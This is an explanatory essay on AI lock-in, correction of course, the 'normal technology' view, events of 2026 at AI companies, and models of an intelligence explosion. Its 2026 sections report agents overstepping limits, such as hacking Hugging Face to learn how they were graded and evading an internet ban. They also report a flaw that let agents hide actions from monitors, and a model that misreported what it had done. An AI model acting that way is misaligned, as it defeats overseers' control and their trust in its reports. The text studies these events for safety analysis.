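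Very long lives could help a regime last, because death has regularly removed rulers and their ideas. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could copy his mind into a computer and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine that ended ageing would have a weaker effect, because a ruler who never aged could still lose a war or an election. Forethought cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicating that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Long life therefore preserves a regime only if something else protects it from rivals and rebels, and if the ruler's aims don't change over the centuries.

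Values change partly because children don't simply adopt their parents' views. This source of change could weaken, because most future minds may be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and parents might eventually be able to choose their children's. A dictator could then create a population with no wish to rebel and rule it without surveillance. Democracies, with the best intentions, could use the same power to make one generation's moral opinions permanent. Either outcome would require the ability to instil preferences that experience doesn't change, and enough control over who creates new minds to stop dissenters from designing theirs differently.

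People might learn to modify their own beliefs and desires. A religious believer could choose to be certain of their faith whatever the evidence, or a party member could prove their loyalty by making it irrevocable. Some changes would be self-reinforcing, such as a desire to obey a teacher combined with a desire to keep that desire. This would require a precise understanding of minds, which is probably easier to achieve for digital minds than for brains. It would affect the long-run future only if the people who used it also held power for a very long time.

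**The end of technological upheaval.** New technology has often overturned old values and rulers. Printing, for example, helped Protestantism to spread. If a civilisation eventually discovers nearly everything useful, this source of change will end, and advanced AI could meanwhile help rulers to predict disasters and avoid mistakes. This path to lock-in requires the supply of disruptive inventions to be limited. It also takes effect late, so a regime would first have to survive what might be the fastest period of invention in history.

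**Concentrated power.** Competition forces governments to change, but a world government or an unrivalled superpower would have no competitors. To reach that position, one country or company would need a lead that others couldn't close. *How to Make the Future Better* describes a way to do this without war. Whoever first claimed the unowned resources of the solar system might gain a billion times the solar energy that reaches Earth, and could outgrow everyone else. Concentrated power doesn't by itself settle the future, because a dictator could reflect and step down. MacAskill expects that one wouldn't, because people who seize power are more likely than average to be cruel or narcissistic and need never listen to critics.

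Several powers could share the world permanently if none could conquer another. Castles and trenches once favoured defenders, but attackers eventually found ways to overcome these defences. MacAskill thinks defenders might keep their advantage between star systems, in which case the first division of space would have permanent effects. Under a "finders keepers" rule, the groups strongest when settlement began could keep their share forever, while an auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Owners could still trade or give away what they had, but the final distribution would depend heavily on the first one.

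This last mechanism could work without a tyrant or a plan to control the future, but only if defence keeps its advantage even against the most advanced weapons possible and settlement begins before people have agreed on a fair division. Nobody can know today whether the first condition will hold. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies, so settlement could begin soon after an intelligence explosion. *How to Make the Future Better* suggests delaying widespread settlement to keep options open.

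The mechanisms are more powerful together than separately. An immortal dictator without loyal machines could still face a coup, and a regime with loyal machines could still lose a war to a stronger country. But a regime wouldn't need them all at once, since rulers who were secure for ten years could use that time to make themselves secure for twenty more.

### How much this century might settle

MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, and he attributes most of the fall to events other than extinction or AI takeover. The estimate is a personal judgement, and it is consistent with very different forecasts. For example, there could be a one-in-three chance that this century's events completely settle the value of the future and otherwise no change, or a certainty that they will narrow the range of possible values somewhat.

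His claim about the causes depends on how value is distributed among the surviving futures. The earlier figures were 0.8 for the chance of surviving and 0.1 for the value if we do. With those figures, if a tenth of surviving futures are worth 1 and the rest almost nothing, whether we survive this century explains only 2% of the variance. If surviving futures are instead spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, it explains 38%, which is more than MacAskill's third. His estimate therefore makes most sense if a few surviving futures are vastly better than the others.

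MacAskill thinks AGI will very probably arrive this century. He cites the forecasting site Metaculus, which in 2025 put the chance at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. If those forecasts are right, the tools for lock-in will probably exist. Someone must also want to use them and succeed. MacAskill finds that likely because rulers have often tried to entrench themselves, and because immortality would give them a selfish reason to care about the distant future.

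MacAskill challenges people who accept that an AI takeover would be bad in the long run but doubt that anyone can compare the long-run effects of other events. AI systems that took over would probably build a civilisation of their own, so calling the takeover bad means judging one lasting civilisation to be worse than another. If people can make that judgement, he sees no strong reason why they couldn't also compare a world under American dominance with one under Chinese dominance.

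An event can also settle the future even if nobody can predict whether the result will be good. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* proposes adding such events to MacAskill's list. For example, if everyone could align their own AI agents, that might strongly affect the long-run outcome in ways that are impossible to foresee. The variance in possible outcomes would fall as the consequences became clear, but nobody would have known in advance whether to encourage or prevent the change.

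### Whether some lock-in would be good

Most people would like some things never to change. Forethought's examples are basic human rights and a ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation. A society that refuses to make anything permanent also remains exposed to people willing to make their own rule permanent. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a tyrant will take permanent control, the chance that it happens within 10,000 years is 63%. MacAskill acknowledges the force of this reasoning. A committed democrat could think it morally reckless to leave the future open to a later fascist takeover.

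One objection to locking in values is that nobody could later correct a mistake. If the rulers of 1700 had been able to lock in their values, they might have made slavery permanent. Stein's *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill* explains that MacAskill opposes imposing our values on later generations because they will probably understand more than we do. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes passages from his book in which he recommends making as much moral progress as possible before any lock-in. Ideally, humanity would make itself safe and then spend centuries debating what a good society is before doing anything irreversible.

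Whether to lock in a constitution now or wait depends on how much people would learn by waiting and how dangerous the wait would be. Suppose a constitution written today has a 60% chance of being a good one to keep forever, and a century of debate would raise that to 80%. If there is a 10% chance that a tyrant takes permanent control during that century, waiting gives a 72% chance of a good result and is the better choice. If the chance is 30%, waiting gives only 56%, and acting now is better. The break-even point is 25%. Nobody can estimate these numbers well, and people who are eager to lock in their own values will tend to overestimate both their wisdom and the danger of delay.

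Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest a compromise in which an institution resists all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Even this would lock in answers to some contested questions, such as who can vote. If digital minds could vote, they might soon outnumber human voters and control the government. If they couldn't, billions of beings might never have a say in how others treat them. Protecting an open future might also require some of the same AI enforcement that a tyrant would use, so people would have to trust whoever built the system not to change what it protected.

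## The view that societies correct course and trajectories reverse

A takeover, a collapse or a permanent tyranny can happen only if people fail to correct the problems leading to it in time. People have often corrected problems with earlier technologies, though usually after some damage. Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within an hour. Regulators then introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading during extreme price swings. Some writers expect AI to follow this pattern, and think that forecasts of disaster leave out most of the responses that would counteract problems.

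### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they don't use "normal" to mean minor or predictable. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that the original paper's title would ideally have been "AI as Technology". They reject the idea that AI will determine its own future, and they doubt that its effects will arrive all at once when it reaches some level of ability.

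The argument starts by distinguishing three stages, which are inventing a method, building a product with it, and getting people to use the product. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a new method changes little until organisations have reorganised their work around it.

Safety concerns slow adoption where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior to make decisions about them, for example in criminal justice and insurance. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. More complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. The health software company Epic sold a sepsis detection tool that looked accurate in tests, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals, the tool missed two thirds of cases.

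Organisations also change slowly. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. The gains came when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Generative AI seemed to spread faster, with 40% of American adults using it by August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now old, but in July 2026 Narayanan still held that the transformation would take decades (Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*).

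The need for real-world testing also limits how fast AI can improve. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through practice too, but they took more than two decades to develop because engineers had to make each round of road testing safe before attempting a larger one.

If these limits hold, AI could improve suddenly without its effects being sudden. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in one essay, summarised in their list *At a glance*, that no capability threshold will bring sudden impacts. People would then have years to notice problems and respond. Companies would try an AI system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, and would drop it if it did badly. Regulators and customers would punish careless companies. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Cruise, a self-driving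 car company that lost its licence and fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo.

Self-driving cars alone are thin evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe how social media went differently. Critics have blamed its recommendation systems for many harms, but regulators have been slow to act and researchers still disagree about the effects. When a self-driving car hits someone, people can see what happened and whose car it was, but they can't easily tell how much a recommendation system contributed to a society becoming more distrustful. Slow adoption therefore helps only if people can identify the harm and its cause, and many of the harms in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis are more like those of social media.

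Narayanan and Kapoor's main policy is resilience, which means preparing to limit harm and recover from it wherever it occurs. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in a few hands. Nonproliferation makes sense if the main danger is one threshold that nobody must cross. But if it fails, for instance because someone steals a model, a society that relied on it has few other defences. Nonproliferation also leaves many products dependent on a few models, so a single flaw could affect all of them.

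Some measures, such as warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help in either case. Others would reduce one danger and worsen the other. Releasing models for anyone to download spreads power and gives defenders better tools, but it could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and preparing to change course. That advice is hard to follow with open models, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it.

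### What the events of 2026 changed

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of the labour market but not their view of safety. They point out that their argument about misuse never relied on slow adoption, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. The danger from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

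People who hold this view are fairly hopeful about defenders. Automated tools have long been far better than unaided people at finding security flaws, and defenders made them a standard part of protection. But they accept that early internet attacks upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, and that AI could do so again, putting schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. Slow adoption adds to this risk. A hospital that takes ten years to reorganise its work around AI gives its staff time to adjust, but if it takes just as long to adopt AI defences, it stays more vulnerable to attack during those years.

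A more serious revision followed in September 2026. Two months earlier, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had gained internet access during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. According to *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), published in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, the original essay gave too little attention to risks during development and testing, overstated how likely companies were to take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as hacking.

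The mistake about development damages the original argument most. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought that AI's benefits and risks came mainly from its use, so the speed of progress in AI methods had little direct effect on them. But the agents hacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. Slow adoption by hospitals, courts and factories can't prevent an accident inside the company that builds the AI.

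The newsletter also claims an important success for the original view, which implied that rogue behaviour would become visible before it was disastrous. In 2026 the agents were bad at hiding their tracks and far from causing serious harm. Known methods of control, meaning safeguards outside the model such as monitoring and restricted access, would have prevented the hack. The essay therefore recommends investing more in control, making companies liable for what their agents do, and setting standards for how they are run.

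The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI would be slow to spread, that progress has strict speed limits, and that control is enough without alignment. The hack doesn't settle whether control is enough. Better control would have stopped those agents, but it also has to stop later ones that are better at finding gaps and hiding what they do.

### Resistance and the social singularity

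Narayanan and Kapoor rely mostly on institutions that adapt. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička gives a larger role to conflict. He criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment and accumulating harm because they include feedback that worsens the risks but none that counteracts them, and hardly anyone in them fights back.

Jedlička begins with the idea that people respond to their interpretation of events, which may be wrong. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, if people blame AI for job losses that had other causes, AI companies will still face their anger.

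Beliefs matter politically when people organise around them. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike for rules on the use of AI, and other opponents have gone on hunger strike or tried to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data. Jedlička also expects countermobilisation, in which workers, companies and investors who depend on AI could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" to defend it against a movement of people it has harmed.

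The same division could arise in private life. People may become attached to AI companions and carers, and then defend them. Or they may feel that an AI that constantly advises and watches them is taking away their freedom, and rebel against it. Psychologists call this second response reactance.

Countries may also diverge. Jedlička suggests that the European Union's protections for workers could soften job losses, and that China's government could control both the use of AI and public debate about it, while the United States relies more on voluntary measures. A single worldwide slide into disempowerment would then be unlikely. But divergence doesn't protect a country from harms that cross borders, such as cyberattacks.

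Jedlička's most original idea is the social singularity. In writing about AI, "singularity" usually means a technological threshold, such as the arrival of AGI, after which everything changes. A social singularity is a break in social life that occurs when people expect such a threshold and their response becomes powerful enough to redirect the development, use or governance of AI. The technology might never reach the threshold, perhaps because the response prevents it. A forecast of superintelligence could therefore turn out false because people acted on it, as a flood warning does when people build a dam. The forecast could also help bring superintelligence about, if governments that expect a rival to get there first spend heavily on a race.

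Although Jedlička thinks that societies resist, he doesn't expect smooth adjustment. He cites research on social thresholds, including the sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 model of riots, which shows how a tiny difference can cause a sudden break. In a crowd of 100 people, one will riot whatever the others do, one will join once there is one rioter, another once there are two, and so on up to 99. The first rioter brings in the second, who brings in the third, until all 100 are rioting. But if the person who needed to see one rioter needs to see two instead, the first person riots alone. The two crowds are so similar that an opinion poll could hardly have detected the difference.

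A break of this kind might halt AI or entrench it. Jedlička notes that if a government suppresses an uprising, the existing order may emerge stronger, for decades or permanently. The attempt to correct course could then cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent.

His critique convincingly identifies what the gradual scenarios leave out, but it is hard to test as a forecast. He does not say how much a response has to redirect AI to count as a social singularity, and he accepts that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest erupts. His view is therefore compatible with both years of calm and a revolution next month.

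### OpenAI's pauses

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had slowed down. The reasons it gave in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* included the Hugging Face hack and early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety rules. OpenAI was therefore responding partly to a threshold it expected, which is Jedlička's mechanism on a small scale.

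The slowdown included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on models meant for release. OpenAI also introduced a rule, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). If automated monitors alerted staff to worrying activity and staff couldn't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they had to pause the run immediately.

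An incident on 20 September tested the new safeguards. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, an agent that was supposed to look for information without using the internet got around the restriction and asked an outside chatbot for help 18 times. The monitors raised an alert, but the automatic shutdown failed. Staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert, five times as long as the August rule allowed. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models.

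This time OpenAI looked harder for weaknesses by having teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. Training now runs without live internet access. In November OpenAI also described a system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem and give the order.

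During the pause, OpenAI also cancelled the release of a separate model, GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised concerns. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to act without permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. This is better evidence of correction than the pause alone, because OpenAI gave up a product it had already built, though it still hoped to train later models from the same base.

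OpenAI still decided when its safeguards were good enough to restart training. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its safeguards, but they had not verified this when The Straits Times published *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* in October 2026.

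Competition also continued. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* described Meta as speeding up. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman discussed a joint pause with other companies, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, expected agreement to be difficult. Granovetter's crowd suggests why one company's pause might lead to many others, or to none if no rival is willing to be second.

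It is also unclear how much public pressure contributed. The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами* notes that the August announcement came a week after Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that AI companies halt development. But if the two-week pause was already over when OpenAI announced it, it began before Sanders made his demand.

In Page's terms, the September incident affected the next outcome, but there is no evidence yet that it affected the long run. An 11-day pause also falls well short of a social singularity.

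### Anthropic's withdrawn models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. A June executive order had called for a voluntary framework to give the government early access to leading models, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

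The withdrawal shows that a government can take leading models off the market quickly. It is weaker evidence of correction than OpenAI's repairs, because officials can lift such an order whether or not the models have become safer. An order that covers only released models would also not have applied to the September incident, which happened during training.

Nor is it the kind of correction that Narayanan and Kapoor want. In their May essay, written before the withdrawal, they call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for them, and bypasses normal democratic procedures. The order to Anthropic restricted a developer instead of the people who might misuse its models, and relied on executive power. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such measures more burdensome and less effective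 than investing in resilience, and warned that governments that failed to make that investment would be driven to them.

### When correction might stop working

All these corrections took place at roughly the present pace of AI development. Suppose some harm doubles every year and a society needs two years to respond. The harm will quadruple before the society responds. If the harm instead doubles every two months, it will be 4,096 times as large by then. If the society also cuts its response time to four months, the harm will only quadruple, as before.

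AI can speed up some kinds of correction, as OpenAI showed when it used agents to find flaws in its own systems. Elections, court cases and treaties are harder to speed up. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that regulation might fail if people adopted AI so quickly that regulators could not intervene in time. They had seen no such case in consequential work, and they proposed watching the speed of adoption closely.

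Faster progress would also put a company that pauses further behind its rivals. During OpenAI's 11-day pause in training, its rivals could gain 11 days of progress. If AI research ran ten times as fast, they could gain the equivalent of 110 days at today's rate. A company willing to fall 11 days behind might refuse to fall 110 days behind, even though the danger would probably be greater.

Correction can also fail for a different reason, which is that the people who resist lose their bargaining power. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. Jedlička expects resistance to AI to be stronger than past resistance to machines, because many of the workers it threatens are highly skilled and may be better able to organise. But if AI can do their jobs, a company can wait out the strike or replace the strikers. His nineteenth-century examples show that people fight back, but they don't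 show that resistance succeeds, and he accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Jedlička also warns against survivorship bias. Societies have often escaped technological traps, but this does not guarantee that they would escape one created by AI more capable than people.

A social singularity would therefore be more likely to change the course of AI if it came early, while governments and companies still needed the people who objected. In 2026 some of the most effective objections came from inside the industry. Siddiqui links OpenAI's new caution partly to resignations and to public warnings from former researchers, and its own researchers' concerns helped to stop GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had reason to listen to its researchers because it could not build its models without them. If AI took over their research, progress could speed up just as they lost that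 influence.

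## Does automating AI research cross a threshold into runaway growth?

AI companies still need human researchers, but AI systems are taking over more of their work. If they took over all of it, each improvement in AI would also improve the workforce that produces the next one. This positive feedback might cause an intelligence explosion, in which AI-driven progress compresses years of advances into months or less. Negative feedback works against it, because researchers find the easy ideas first and later ones take more effort. A standard economic model shows when the positive feedback is stronger.

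### Deriving the threshold

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much AI work, and let L be the amount of research labour. In a model that goes back to the economist Charles Jones,

dA/dt is proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is the rate at which software improves. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help. It is usually 1 or less, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the workforce stays the same size, the percentage growth rate of A falls by about 30% each time A doubles. (These symbols are unrelated to the λ, β and r in the earlier models of urns and tipping.)

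While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation, the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run is proportional to A. Replacing L with a constant times A gives

dA/dt is proportional to A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. The returns to research effort, r, are λ/β, so the growth rate rises when r is above 1.

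Most published estimates use r for λ/β, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses it for the exponent on A, which is 1 + λ − β, so the two are easy to confuse. Both have their threshold at 1, but their values can differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, λ/β is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.1. From here on, r means only λ/β.

r determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between λ and β determines how strongly. In the example, the growth rate rises by only 7% each time A doubles, so software would have to become ten billion times as efficient before it was improving ten times as fast, and it might well reach its limits first. With λ = 0.96 and β = 0.8, r is still 1.2, but software would only have to become about 1.8 million times as efficient to improve ten times as fast.

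Growth changes only gradually as r crosses the threshold of 1. If β is 0.5 and software becomes 1,000 times as efficient, growth speeds up by about 3% when r is 1.01 and slows down by about 3% when r is 0.99. In the tipping-point equation, by contrast, a tiny rise in h past its critical value makes the system jump.

Automation could also cause a large jump in speed whatever the value of r. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems. Leading companies now employ thousands. Suppose the workforce becomes 1,000 times as large, λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5, which makes r 0.8. Progress would start about 16 times as fast as before and then slow, but it would still be ten times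 as fast when software had become 100 times as efficient. Progress could therefore be too fast to manage even if r is below 1, unless something other than labour holds research back.

### Why accelerating growth need not run away

When r is above 1, the equation implies that A becomes infinite at a finite time. Take dA/dt = A^1.1, starting from A = 1. An exponential curve that began at the same rate would reach about 8,100 at time 9. This curve reaches ten billion at time 9 and grows without limit as time approaches 10. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, since the model would stop fitting reality first. He also argues that growth of this kind is harder to achieve than the equation suggests.

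The equation assumes that progress depends on a power of A. If dA/dt is A log A instead, A grows faster than exponentially but stays finite at every date. Each squaring of A takes the same time, so going from 10 to 100 takes as long as going from 100 to 10,000. A would need infinitely many squarings to become infinite, which would take forever. Ord suggests that growth could follow this pattern if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of the total, because they learn a little from one another. He accepts that this is a narrow case, which duplicated work or a shortage of ideas could easily rule out.

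His more important correction is to account for the time it takes to go around the feedback loop, which he calls the generation time. The equation treats feedback as instantaneous, but a company has to design and train an AI system before that system can help build the next one. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a limited number of generations fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite improvement, so A cannot become infinite in that period, however large the improvements are.

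Ord illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI researchers run on the computers they are improving. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, which is about how long a large training run can take today, the first four doublings still take 3.75 years, and after that growth is exponential, though still extremely fast, with speed increasing 16-fold each year.

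Growth can have a vertical asymptote only if generation times approach zero fast enough for their total to be finite. As with the waiting times in the urn, times that shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up without limit, while times that shrink as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on have a finite total. In the second case, even a fixed improvement per generation would produce an asymptote.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but the gains will probably run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Improving pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from data, takes months. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology takes decades. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up as AI shortened generation times, continue at a faster exponential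 rate once they could get no shorter, and then level off near some limit.

Measuring returns today can't settle whether growth will run away, because that depends on returns at levels of A that nobody has reached. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. That is faster than exponential growth, but if the pattern continues, growth in the hundredth month will be 1,000%, which is enormous but finite. Ord still counts measured acceleration as limited evidence for an explosion. It is limited because tiny differences near the border change the long-run result and the available measurements are rough.

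The choice of measure can also mislead. An AI system that never makes mistakes on some set of tasks has an infinite average time between failures, but it isn't infinitely intelligent. Ord makes the same point about METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The time horizon could go to infinity while the system still lacked abilities that the tasks don't test, such as creativity.

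### Whether compute holds research back

AI researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If testing each idea takes a large experiment, a million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips will spend most of their time waiting. The extra researchers will be far more useful if careful thought can replace some of the experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute in research. They find that the conditions for an explosion fall into three cases:

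- If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute, and the threshold stays at r = 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, extra labour helps, but only part of λ counts. If compute has a weight of two thirds in research and labour one third, an r of 1.2 is worth only 0.4.
- If σ is below 1, the amount of compute sets a ceiling on research effort. Progress can then run away only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion as well.

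To estimate σ, they studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between 2014 and 2024, as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The more a company shifts towards compute when this happens, the more easily it can presumably substitute compute for researchers, or the reverse. The basic calculation gave a σ of 2.58, which would allow an explosion.

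But useful experiments may need to be nearly as large as the latest models, which have grown enormously. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation using the number of near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. This time they estimated σ at −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

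The data are too weak to show which calculation is right. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they used one news report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which could make the second estimate badly wrong.

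More efficient software doesn't remove the compute bottleneck by itself, because it improves experiments and frontier models in the same proportion. Learning from smaller experiments might help. If a test at a thousandth of full size is reliable, a company can run 1,000 tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. But this gain happens only once unless AI keeps getting better at predicting large-scale results from small tests. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models, but that they may learn little from small tests about what works at ever larger scales.

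### Other feedback loops and unfinished automation

Even if software research can't sustain an explosion alone, AI could also speed up research on chips and other technologies. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

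If each doubling of research effort produces 0.8 doublings of software efficiency and 0.3 doublings of chip performance, neither would sustain an explosion alone. But the size of the AI workforce depends on both, so each doubling of effort produces 1.1 doublings of the workforce, and progress accelerates. In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, automating all software research and just 5% of research in other sectors produces a singularity, meaning a vertical asymptote, within six years.

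Ord's argument is a reason not to read that result literally. A loop that includes hardware is also slower than one that includes only software, because new chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. Including hardware makes an eventual acceleration more likely, but it does much less to support a forecast that everything will change within months.

Another weakness of the basic model is that it treats many mediocre researchers as equivalent to a few brilliant ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that this would make enough first-year computer science students better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's alternative model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit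 of compute.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. Even if an AI does nine tenths of a project instantly, human researchers still have to do the last tenth. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the total AI workforce does not grow. In this model, capability and efficiency therefore have separate returns, and a software explosion requires both returns to exceed 1. It doesn't require full automation, provided that the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking fast enough.

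### Estimates of r

Nobody has fully automated AI research, so estimates of r have to come from research by people. If software has improved at a steady percentage rate while the research workforce has grown, the extra researchers must have just offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In the equation, λ times the growth rate of the workforce then equals β times the growth rate of software efficiency, so we can estimate r by dividing software growth by workforce growth. On Tadepalli's figures, efficiency doubles about 1.33 times a year and research staff about 1.24 times, which gives an r of about 1.07.

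Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes a similar comparison and concludes that software is probably improving faster than research effort is growing. Several other researchers have estimated r for particular fields. The table gives the values Tadepalli collected, along with Tadepalli's own estimate for efficiency.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value | Range |
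|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill measured research labour in three fields by counting the authors who published papers in each, and compared this with gains in training efficiency. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for reinforcement learning is 0.38 to 2.71. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

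Chan and colleagues use the average of Ho and Whitfill's results, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, to calculate how fast progress might accelerate after full automation. If the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. After about a year and a half, progress is ten times as fast as today.

That timeline depends on a λ above 1, which means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Most models assume the opposite. With the same r of 1.39 but a λ of 1, the tenfold acceleration takes 23 months instead of 17. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, it takes about five years, if software can improve that much at all. So people who agree that r is above 1 can still reasonably disagree about whether to expect an explosion.

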